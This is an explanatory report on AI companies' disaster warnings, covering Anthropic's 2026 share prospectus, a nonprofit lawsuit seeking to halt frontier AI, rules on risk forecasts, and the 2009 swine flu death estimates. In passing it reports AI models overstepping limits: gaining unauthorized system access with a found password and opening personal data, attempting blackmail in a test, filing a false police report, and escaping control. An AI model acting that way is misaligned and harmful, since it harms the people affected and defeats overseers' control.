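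The announcement supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can hold back without a binding commitment to do so. But the pause covers only general release, which is a smaller step than halting training, and Anthropic can end it at any time. Mowshowitz had pledged in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, but in early December the pause was only days old.

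On the same day, OpenAI proposed a way to address the problem of pausing alone. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The commitment would again be conditional, but rivals would make it together.

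Such an agreement needs a trigger that every company can measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. On 4 December Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can improve a model at difficult tasks without improving its text prediction. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

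## Anthropic's share prospectus and the lawsuit of November 2026

A company largely chooses what to put in its safety framework, but when it sells shares to the public, US law requires it to describe what could go wrong. In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned potential shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On 12 November, four nonprofits cited an amended version of the prospectus in a lawsuit that seeks to stop Anthropic and four rivals from developing more advanced models.

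### What Anthropic told investors

Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), about 80 of the 261 pages in the draft's main body (about 31%) dealt with risk, and 48 described the business. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had used about 38 of 277 pages (about 14%) for risk in its prospectus. The public version of Anthropic's prospectus had 93 pages of risks out of 335, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

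The length of the prospectus's risk section is a poor measure of how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is, because the section also covers the company's dispute with the Pentagon, its reliance on a few large customers, and local opposition to data centres. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people consider its technology a threat to human survival.

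The warning about humanity is conditional, which most headlines left out. As Ortutay quotes it, the danger arises if developers build and run advanced systems without enough safeguards and oversight, "particularly if such systems were misused, replicated, weaponized" or allowed a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic presented this as a concern that people hold, including people "within our organization". (An S-1 is the form a company files before it first sells shares to the public.) The company described a scenario and gave no probability for it. Nolan's title is accurate, since extinction is among the listed risks, but a reader who doesn't know what a risk factor is could take it for a prediction.

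The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that existential risk comes up only briefly in the prospectus and "in the passive voice", and that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound normal.

Mills reported that the prospectus also disclosed past incidents in which four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic also described its plans, calling a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

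### Why companies list unlikely events

In US securities law, a risk factor is something that makes a company's shares a speculative or risky investment. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to describe the important ones when they first sell shares and in regular reports afterwards. Companies don't have to estimate how likely each risk is, and they rarely do.

Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, whether a possible event matters to investors depends on its probability and its magnitude. A remote event can therefore belong on the list if it would ruin the company. Lawyers also have reason to include it because investors who lose money may sue over a missing warning. Suppose an extra paragraph costs $50,000 in legal fees and a lawsuit over its absence would cost $500 million. The paragraph is worth adding if it lowers the chance of that lawsuit by more than 0.01 percentage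 points. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from such a list about which events the company expects.

This reasoning is less convincing for human extinction, since no one would be alive to sue. It better fits the smaller disasters described in the same pages. For example, Anthropic warned that a serious accident with any developer's model could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business.

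### When "could" is misleading

A warning that something could happen may mislead investors if it already has. Google found that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' data, and it kept the discovery quiet. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept warning in general terms that cybersecurity risks could affect its business, and told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Rhode Island, which had invested pension money in Alphabet, sued for securities fraud, according to Justia's *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021). A lower court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit revives Alphabet securities fraud lawsuit* quotes the judges' objection that Alphabet had not alerted readers that some of the risks "may already have come to fruition".

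The same court ruled similarly on Facebook two years later. Facebook's annual report for 2016 had described the misuse of users' data by outsiders as something that might happen. The shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023) explains that the court held this allegation was enough to challenge the statements as false. Robbins Geller, a law firm for the investors, quotes the court's description of companies that warn risks "could" occur "when, in fact, those risks had already materialized".

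Both rulings came at a stage when a court assumes that the plaintiffs' version of the facts is true and decides only whether the case may continue, so neither was a finding of fraud. The law also varies across the country. Alphabet argued in a petition to the Supreme Court that six appeals courts were split over whether risk factors should cover only the future, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

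The rulings help in reading Anthropic's prospectus. Reuters paraphrased the September draft as a warning that the company's models *could* show behaviour "resembling blackmail", although Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test with an invented scenario more than a year earlier. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that its models *have* behaved this way. The two reporters may have paraphrased the same passage differently, but the second wording is much safer in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. If Anthropic's lawyers followed these cases, an unqualified "could" in the prospectus should mean that the company knows of no instance so far, but it does not show how likely one is.

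### The complaint and its quotations

On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously doing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

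The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, so that each version helps to build a better one
- developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence
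- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also allege a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or to the public's enjoyment of property. A private plaintiff can sue under the unfair practices law only if it has lost money or property. The groups claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

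Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with incidents, including the July attack by OpenAI's models and a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. It then covers what the companies and their leaders have said about the future. The plaintiffs allege that the companies "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disaster, and say that the companies are unfortunately "not wrong."

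The plaintiffs are using these statements as admissions. Courts usually restrict the use of second-hand remarks as evidence, but a plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own words against it. The companies will also find it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction, because their own chief executives have described it. But the complaint's opening pages contain several different kinds of quotations.

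| Speaker | What the plaintiffs quote or report | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2025 | A 25% risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | Forecast with a number but no date |
| Sam Altman, now at OpenAI, 2015 | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | Forecast in words |
| Altman, February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | Ranking of threats; even the greatest could be unlikely |
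| Elon Musk, SpaceX, 2023 | AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" | Hedged possibility |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" | Two hedged possibilities |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Statement about the size of a loss if it happens |
| Altman, 2016 | He "prep[s] for survival" in case AI attacks | Contingency plan |
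| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence" | Aim, in a list of concerns |

Only the first two are forecasts of disaster, and only Amodei's includes a number. Altman followed his by saying that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime, so he may have been half joking. His survival preparations are also weak evidence, because a rich man can easily afford to stockpile supplies. He wrote the February 2015 remark before OpenAI existed, so it is hard to hold against the company as an admission.

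### What the leaders' numbers refer to

Amodei's 25% is the plaintiffs' best quotation, but it is easy to overstate. Swenson reports that Amodei also gave a 75% chance that AI's future goes well. He was talking about AI in general, so the 25% isn't an estimate of the harm Anthropic's own models will do. A future that goes "really, really badly" might not mean extinction, but Nolan described Amodei's estimate, which she gave as 10% to 25%, as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

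The plaintiffs add that, according to Amodei, "this threat" includes a large-scale biological attack. For that they cite a news story from July 2023, published more than two years before the story they cite for the 25%. Amodei may well have had biological weapons in mind both times. But because the plaintiffs joined two separate statements, a reader could easily think he had put a 25% probability on something that included a biological attack.

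Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more precise forecast in September 2026, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he also stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence. The Straits Times reported his forecast as the probability "that AI could kill humans", which drops "all" and adds "could". This changes the meaning, because the chance that AI could kill humans is already close to 100%, given its use in war.

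Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates don't conflict, because they are about different events over different periods. Amodei has also given a warning with a date but no probability. Ortutay reports that he warned in September that in six months to a year AI could have the ability to command a swarm of agents and seize the whole internet. Because he said only that this could happen, he won't have been wrong if it hasn't happened by September 2027.

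### From "plausible" to "predicts"

The DeepMind entry in the table is an example of a headline dropping a paper's hedge. In a 145-page paper from 2025, Google DeepMind called it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2030. Fortune wrote in its headline that the paper "Predicts AGI Will Match Human Skills by 2030". The plaintiffs' sentence, that AGI "could plausibly be developed by 2030", is closer to the paper, but their footnote cites the Fortune article, so a judge who checks it will find a much firmer claim than the one in the complaint.

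Someone could use "plausible" for a 15% chance or a 60% one. The plaintiffs add a second possibility, that AGI could cause severe harm, and the chance of disaster is the product of the two. To take invented numbers, if "plausible" meant 20% and "could" meant 5%, the chance of a disaster from AGI built by 2030 would be 1%. Other readers could reasonably choose higher numbers. DeepMind's wording is consistent with either choice, whereas "predicts" suggests that the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 50%.

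### Warning of a disaster and carrying on

The plaintiffs' best argument is that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, and it doesn't depend on any of these forecasts being correct. If Amodei believes his 25% estimate, Anthropic needs a very good reason to keep building more powerful models, and the public is entitled to hear that reason tested in court. If he doesn't believe it, he has been frightening people for some other purpose. A drug company would not be allowed to decide alone whether to carry on if its chief executive gave the whole field a one-in-four chance of ending terribly.

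Anthropic usually answers that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. This was its main reason for dropping its commitment to pause. The argument is weaker here because the plaintiffs want the court to stop five leading American developers together, but it still has some force because a Californian judge can't stop developers in China. Amodei also thinks the odds depend on what developers and governments do. On that view, the 25% is a reason for strong safeguards, but it doesn't imply that every more capable model is unlawful.

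The prospectus may be more useful to the plaintiffs than the executives' numbers, because it is easier to get a court to stop a company from doing something with evidence that the company intends to do it. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, and that it had to keep releasing models to stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz read the core of its business plan as recursive self-improvement, which is the first practice on the nonprofits' list. However, Anthropic's later pause on general releases showed that its intentions can change.

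The allegations about two of the five practices, hacking other people's systems and escaping control, don't depend on a forecast. The plaintiffs allege that both have already happened, and they can try to prove it with incident reports. A judge could therefore rule on these allegations even if reluctant to rule on predictions about the end of the world.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the case and the other companies did not immediately respond. The closest thing to a reply is OpenAI's response to Florida, which asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and argued for policies that cover the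 entire industry, "not just one company". The nonprofits' suit, which names several companies, comes closer to that than Florida's does. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the nonprofits' case, and no defendant had filed a response.

Slowing down also carries legal risks. The plaintiffs in another lawsuit accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

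### Are the warnings publicity?

Some critics think the companies warn of catastrophe because it helps them. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than present harms, such as the use of AI in war. Other experts told the same reporter that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

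Trump's accusation would be wrong if every executive sincerely believed the warnings, but Shoker's could still be right, because a sincere warning can draw attention away from something else.

Anthropic's prospectus gives the critics some support. The company, which was about to ask investors for money, wrote that it believes "the market will reward" safe and trustworthy AI, in effect that a reputation for caution is good for business. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, but earlier in September it had reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week.

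In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois cited its recent pause in training. Anthropic's defenders can add that the law required it to disclose its risks. That requirement explains why the prospectus has a risk section, but it explains less well why the prospectus mentions the fate of humanity. Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. SpaceX was subject to the same requirement and wrote less than half as many pages, though the comparison is rough because SpaceX also builds rockets.

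The legal risk of including the warnings is better evidence that Anthropic was sincere. The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, because the talk set it apart from competitors. But a company's officers and directors have to sign its prospectus, and opponents can use the disclosures in court. Anthropic filed an amended version on 10 November that still contained the warning about insurers, and the nonprofits cited it two days later. Mowshowitz's complaint that the prospectus played down extinction also counts against the publicity theory, at least for investors, because a company using the subject to sell shares would have had little reason to play it down there. However, cautious lawyers could have toned down the prospectus even if the warnings were a sales pitch.

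Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman wrote about the greatest threat to humanity before he had an AI company to promote. These remarks are weak as admissions by SpaceX or OpenAI, but their age is also fairly good evidence that the two men weren't merely advertising a product.

The required filing can't show whether the company is sincerely worried or seeking publicity, because either kind of company would probably include the warning. Suppose someone thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and expects the warning from 95% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones. Finding the warning should raise the probability they assign to sincerity only from 50% to 54%. Private estimates that matched the public ones would be more informative. If 80% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones had such estimates, finding them would raise that probability from 50%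 to 80%.

Other evidence would help. A company that wants regulation for its own protection is likely to favour rules that it can meet more cheaply than its rivals, and to oppose rules that would delay its own models. If the warnings are meant mainly for investors, they should fade once the shares are sold and bad news begins to affect the price. If companies published their safety budgets, the spending would be informative only where it exceeded what a company could earn back through a good reputation.

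If the lawsuit survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which could reveal what staff and executives privately thought the odds were. An internal estimate of 1%, compared with a public estimate of 25%, would support the view that the warnings are publicity. Matching estimates would show that the companies were sincere and strengthen the plaintiffs' case for stopping them.

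## Laws and codes that ask developers for estimates

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to estimate when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their current models, and to share that estimate with the European Commission's AI Office. The office can therefore see what these companies privately expect without a court's help, which the nonprofits in the November lawsuit need. California also regulates safety frameworks, but its law doesn't require a forecast.

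### The European duty to estimate

The code dates from 10 July 2025. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Its safety and security part applies only to the makers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. For models released before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

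The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a framework to include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. These tiers are largely the same as capability thresholds. If a company's best model has reached the second of three tiers for cyberattacks, the company must estimate when it will have a model in the third.

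The company can give a range of times or a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each possible date. It may draw on surveys and forecasts made with other developers. It must explain its reasoning, including its assumptions and uncertainties. A distribution is much more useful than a range. A company that writes "between 6 and 36 months" might be 50% or 95% sure, and unless it says which, nobody can judge afterwards how good the estimate was.

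The only purpose the chapter gives for the estimates is to help the company decide whether its risks are acceptable. Signatories also promise to act if they can foresee that their risks will soon be unacceptable, so a short timeline may oblige a company to act now. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, gives a more practical reason: "To help deploy appropriate mitigations in time".

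Signatories give the AI Office several other statements about the future, in their frameworks or in a report on each model.

| What the company provides | Form the code allows | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| When it will exceed its highest tier so far | A time range or probability distribution, with reasons | Forecast |
| How likely and how severe each harm is | Numbers, or words such as "unlikely" | Forecast |
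| How it will develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ | A general description | Plan and forecast |
| What would undermine its case that the risks are acceptable | A list of foreseeable conditions | Scenarios |

The code's preamble also says the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change", so a company doesn't break a promise by reaching a tier a year earlier than it forecast.

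The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company approving it. But the company has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can also remove sensitive commercial information, and the date when it expects its next big advance is probably among the most sensitive information it has.

### "Foreseeable and material" in California

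California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its thresholds and which safeguards follow from them, but the required subjects don't include dates or probabilities.

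The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

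The definition doesn't attach a number to "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary usage, an event is foreseeable if people can describe how it would happen, even if it probably never will. A 1% chance of thousands of deaths could easily count as both foreseeable and material. So a developer may have to cover such a risk in its Californian framework even if it doesn't think the risk is likely.

The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

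Under these rules, a developer that breaks a promise in its framework has failed to comply with the framework. Forecasts only have to be honest and reasonable, and the exception for them suggests that a developer does not break the law if such a forecast turns out wrong.

### New York's version

An earlier bill for New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, wording that the final version does not use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* called this a narrower standard than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shares some key definitions with the Californian law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk noted that large developers will have to publish frameworks and adhere to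 them.

The most important difference for forecasts may be who can change the rules. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write regulations under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So the state might be able to ask for timelines without passing another law.

The federal government may object to both states' laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

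### What the companies have published

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a framework for the Californian law, on 19 December 2025. It said the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and uses tiers to judge what its models can do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework it keeps for the EU. OpenAI wrote that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that its approach to harmful manipulation was still at an early stage. But the document contains no probabilities or timelines. OpenAI describes the tiers in words, much as it does in its *Preparedness Framework*.

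The top tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's May document has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met in September. If OpenAI gave the AI Office a timeline in May, officials can now check whether the company anticipated Astra's capabilities, but the public can't. The code also calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached. Astra has reached the third and highest tier in the May document, so unless OpenAI has added a fourth, it has no higher cyber tier to forecast.

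Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a forecast without stating one. Google sets "alert thresholds" below the capability level it is worried about, to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. To set a threshold, staff have to judge how fast the models are improving. Google may move the threshold if rapid progress makes the safety buffer inadequate.

Complete public estimates of the kind the code describes are hard to find. METR's template for one has blanks for the percentage chance that a company will exceed its highest cyber tier and the number of months in which this might happen. It also has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, meaning the times by which the company puts the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. OpenAI publicly forecast in November 2025 that its models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future", but gave none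 of these figures.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies in December 2025. It comes from researchers at SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

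The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. All twelve scored below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition, in numbers or in words. METR's template mentions one proposed tolerance that gives both a probability and a severity: at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. People may find that figure shockingly high, but they can dispute it only because it was stated.

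The researchers gave two reasons for stating a tolerance. Without one, a company decides how much risk is acceptable through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can hardly examine that decision. A stated tolerance also makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards, because anyone can see a figure rise from 1% to 5%, whereas a company can keep calling its risks "acceptable" whatever they are. SB 53 helps a little, because it now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks.

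The researchers scored what companies had written, so a company could gain marks for a risk tolerance that its managers never use. They also checked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 and OpenAI's May framework.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, examined five companies' safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It concluded that the frameworks fall short of the "baseline expectations for risk assessment in mature fields", where the worst possible accident is far smaller.

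### The case for numbers

A company can prepare better with a probability distribution than with a single date. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within 12 months and a 50% chance within 30 months, and the security it will need takes 18 months to build. Even if work starts today, there is a more than 10% chance that the company will reach the tier before the security is ready. A manager who looked only at the 30-month midpoint would think there was a year to spare.

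Numbers also allow outsiders to keep score. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the company gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a company that averages 0.25 or higher has predicted its own timelines no better than if it had answered 50% to every question.

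A single forecast proves very little, but the AI Office should receive 20 to 60 timelines in each round if 5 to 15 companies take part. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Suppose every company gives an 80% chance of reaching its next tier for each risk within some period, and these estimates are sound. The chance that no more than two of one company's four forecasts come true is about 18%, so officials couldn't conclude much from that result. The chance that no more than ten of twenty come true is only about 0.3% if the forecasts are independent. In practice they aren't, because one breakthrough could speed up every company at once, so officials would need more than one round to be confident.

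A track record would also be useful to the companies. The code requires them to leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. They can't do this well if nobody wrote down forecasts precise enough to check.

### The case against

Critics can reasonably object that numerical estimates look more exact than they are. Google concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

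Suppose a company estimates the yearly chance of a disaster by multiplying four uncertain factors, each of which could be three times too high or too low, and gets 0.1%. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, but the result could still easily be wrong by a factor of nine, so the true figure might be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.9%. A company that publishes "0.1%" without this range is misleading its readers.

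This is a strong objection to publishing the probability of a disaster, but a much weaker one to publishing timelines. A disaster may never happen, so an estimate of its probability could go unchecked for decades. A forecast that a model will reach a certain tier within 18 months can be checked after 18 months. The objection hardly applies to a risk tolerance, because a tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept. However, a company still needs an estimate of the risk to apply its tolerance.

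One weakness of timelines is that the company itself decides when a model has reached a tier. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, without finding that it was. If the company had forecast an 80% chance of reaching High by that date, it could have said either that the forecast was correct or that it was still open. A timeline is worth scoring only if the company states beforehand whether treating a model as High as a precaution counts as reaching the tier.

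The legal objection is more that liability discourages companies from publishing estimates. If a company published a 5% chance of reaching a dangerous tier within a year while its own researchers' estimates averaged 40%, California could argue that the figure was misleading, and the company would have to show that it was reasonable. SaferAI's researchers note that fines under SB 53 go up to $1 million per violation. Shareholders might also sue, as they have over misleading risk factors. Opponents can also cite a figure in litigation, as the nonprofits suing in San Francisco did when they put Amodei's 25% in the opening pages of their complaint. California's good-faith exception should protect an honest company, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer that the company publish no estimate.

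A company also has a reason to make its timelines too long. If it forecasts that a model will soon reach a tier it can't yet handle, the code obliges it to act, which costs money. Scoring forecasts is the best remedy, since a company whose models repeatedly reach tiers sooner than it forecast will have a bad record.

Publishing estimates would probably also lead to misleading headlines. If a company gave a 30% chance that one of its models would pass its biological tier within a year, a newspaper could report a "30% chance of AI plague", although the figure concerns only what a model can do. Leaving numbers out is a poor defence, because reporters have already turned OpenAI's planning assumption, which contained no number, into a warning of high risk.

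Most of these problems would shrink if the AI Office published the timelines late, perhaps two years after receiving them. By then the companies' plans would be less secret and the forecasts would cause less alarm, but outsiders could still see which companies had predicted their own progress well. Someone would have to check the timelines against what happened, though. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that watching the frontier of AI was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, and asked it to set up a foresight unit.

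## The death tolls in the 2009 swine flu plans

Unlike the disasters described in AI developers' plans, the 2009 swine flu pandemic has already happened, so we can compare its planning figures with the headlines they produced and the number of people who died.

On 16 July 2009 the British government published planning figures that included up to 65,000 deaths. By the following March, officials knew of 457 deaths. On 24 August a panel of President Obama's science advisers released a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The later estimate was about 12,500 deaths. Officials in both countries had stressed that these were not predictions, but people soon regarded both figures as predictions.

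### How officials arrived at 65,000

The virus, a new strain of H1N1 influenza, reached Britain in April. Hospitals and local councils had to start preparing before anyone could measure how widely it would spread or how often it would kill. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, therefore gave them planning assumptions. The largest death toll comes from multiplying the population by the share of people who fall ill, and then by the share of the sick who die:

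62,000,000 × 30% × 0.35% = 65,100.

Lower assumptions gave much lower totals. Walsh (2009), in *Time for concern, not panic*, a post on his BBC blog, listed six.

| | 5% of people fall ill | 10% fall ill | 30% fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the sick die | 3,100 | 6,200 | 19,000 |
| 0.35% of the sick die | 11,000 | 22,000 | 65,000 |

Only two assumptions differ between the totals, one by a factor of 6 and the other by a factor of 3.5, so the largest total is 21 times the smallest. None of the six totals came with a probability.

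The British government calls a severe but plausible planning scenario a "reasonable worst case". *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an official review of the response, explained why the term confused people. Each assumption was a reasonable worst case by itself, but the scenario became less likely as the assumptions were combined. Suppose there was a 10% chance that at least 30% of people would fall ill, and a 10% chance that at least 0.35% of the sick would die. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. It might be even lower, because when scientists discover mild cases that they had missed, they tend to raise their estimate of how many people fall ill and lower their estimate of how often the sick die.

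Before 2009, the national worst case for a flu pandemic was 750,000 deaths, which assumed that half of 60 million people would fall ill and 2.5% of them would die. Even then, officials conceded in a planning document, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, that combining the figures "can be misleading" and that such high rates of both illness and death were "relatively unlikely", but they still recommended using 750,000 for national planning. Under guidance also in the Inquiry's evidence, local planners were to prepare for a lower toll of 210,000 to 315,000 deaths and rely on national help for anything worse.

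Officials used these numbers to plan for handling the dead. According to Hine, the Home Office collected reports in May 2009 from the English and Welsh regions on their preparations, including crematoria, funeral directors and burial space. The regions were making progress on plans for 55,000 deaths, but their plans had gaps for 210,000 to 315,000 deaths, and larger gaps for tolls closer to 750,000. By August, every region had a plan for a scenario of 65,000 deaths.

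Hine warned against reading the national plan as proof that the country could cope with 750,000 deaths. She thought it would be "unsatisfactory" to imply that local services were ready for many thousands more deaths than they could handle. Her warning resembles Lee Clarke's criticism of fantasy documents.

### How 65,000 became a prediction

Sir Liam Donaldson, the chief medical officer for England, gave reporters the figures at a briefing. Hine found that he "took great care" to explain that they were worst-case estimates for planning, and that a number of journalists reported them responsibly. Others did not, and "the impression emerged that the government was 'predicting' 65,000 deaths".

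Walsh had expected this. He wrote that journalists who are given a range tend to "go for the extremes", and he was sure that headline writers would choose 65,000. He thought the number looked "extraordinarily high" given what was happening around the world.

The government then cut its worst case twice in fourteen weeks.

| Published | Share of people who fall ill | Share of the sick who die | Worst-case deaths |
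|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 30% | 0.35% | 65,000 |
| 3 September | 30% | 0.1% | 19,000 |
| 22 October | 12% | About 0.013%, working back from the total | 1,000 more |

The UK government's *Swine Flu Guidance for Planners* (2009), issued with the October figures, explained that the range had been very wide because officials had started with very little data. Planners should lower a worst case once evidence rules out the most severe possibilities. But to someone who had taken 65,000 as a prediction, the revisions would have looked like an admission that the government had been wildly wrong. Deaths stayed within the October worst case. Britain had counted 137 by 29 October and counted about 320 more by 18 March.

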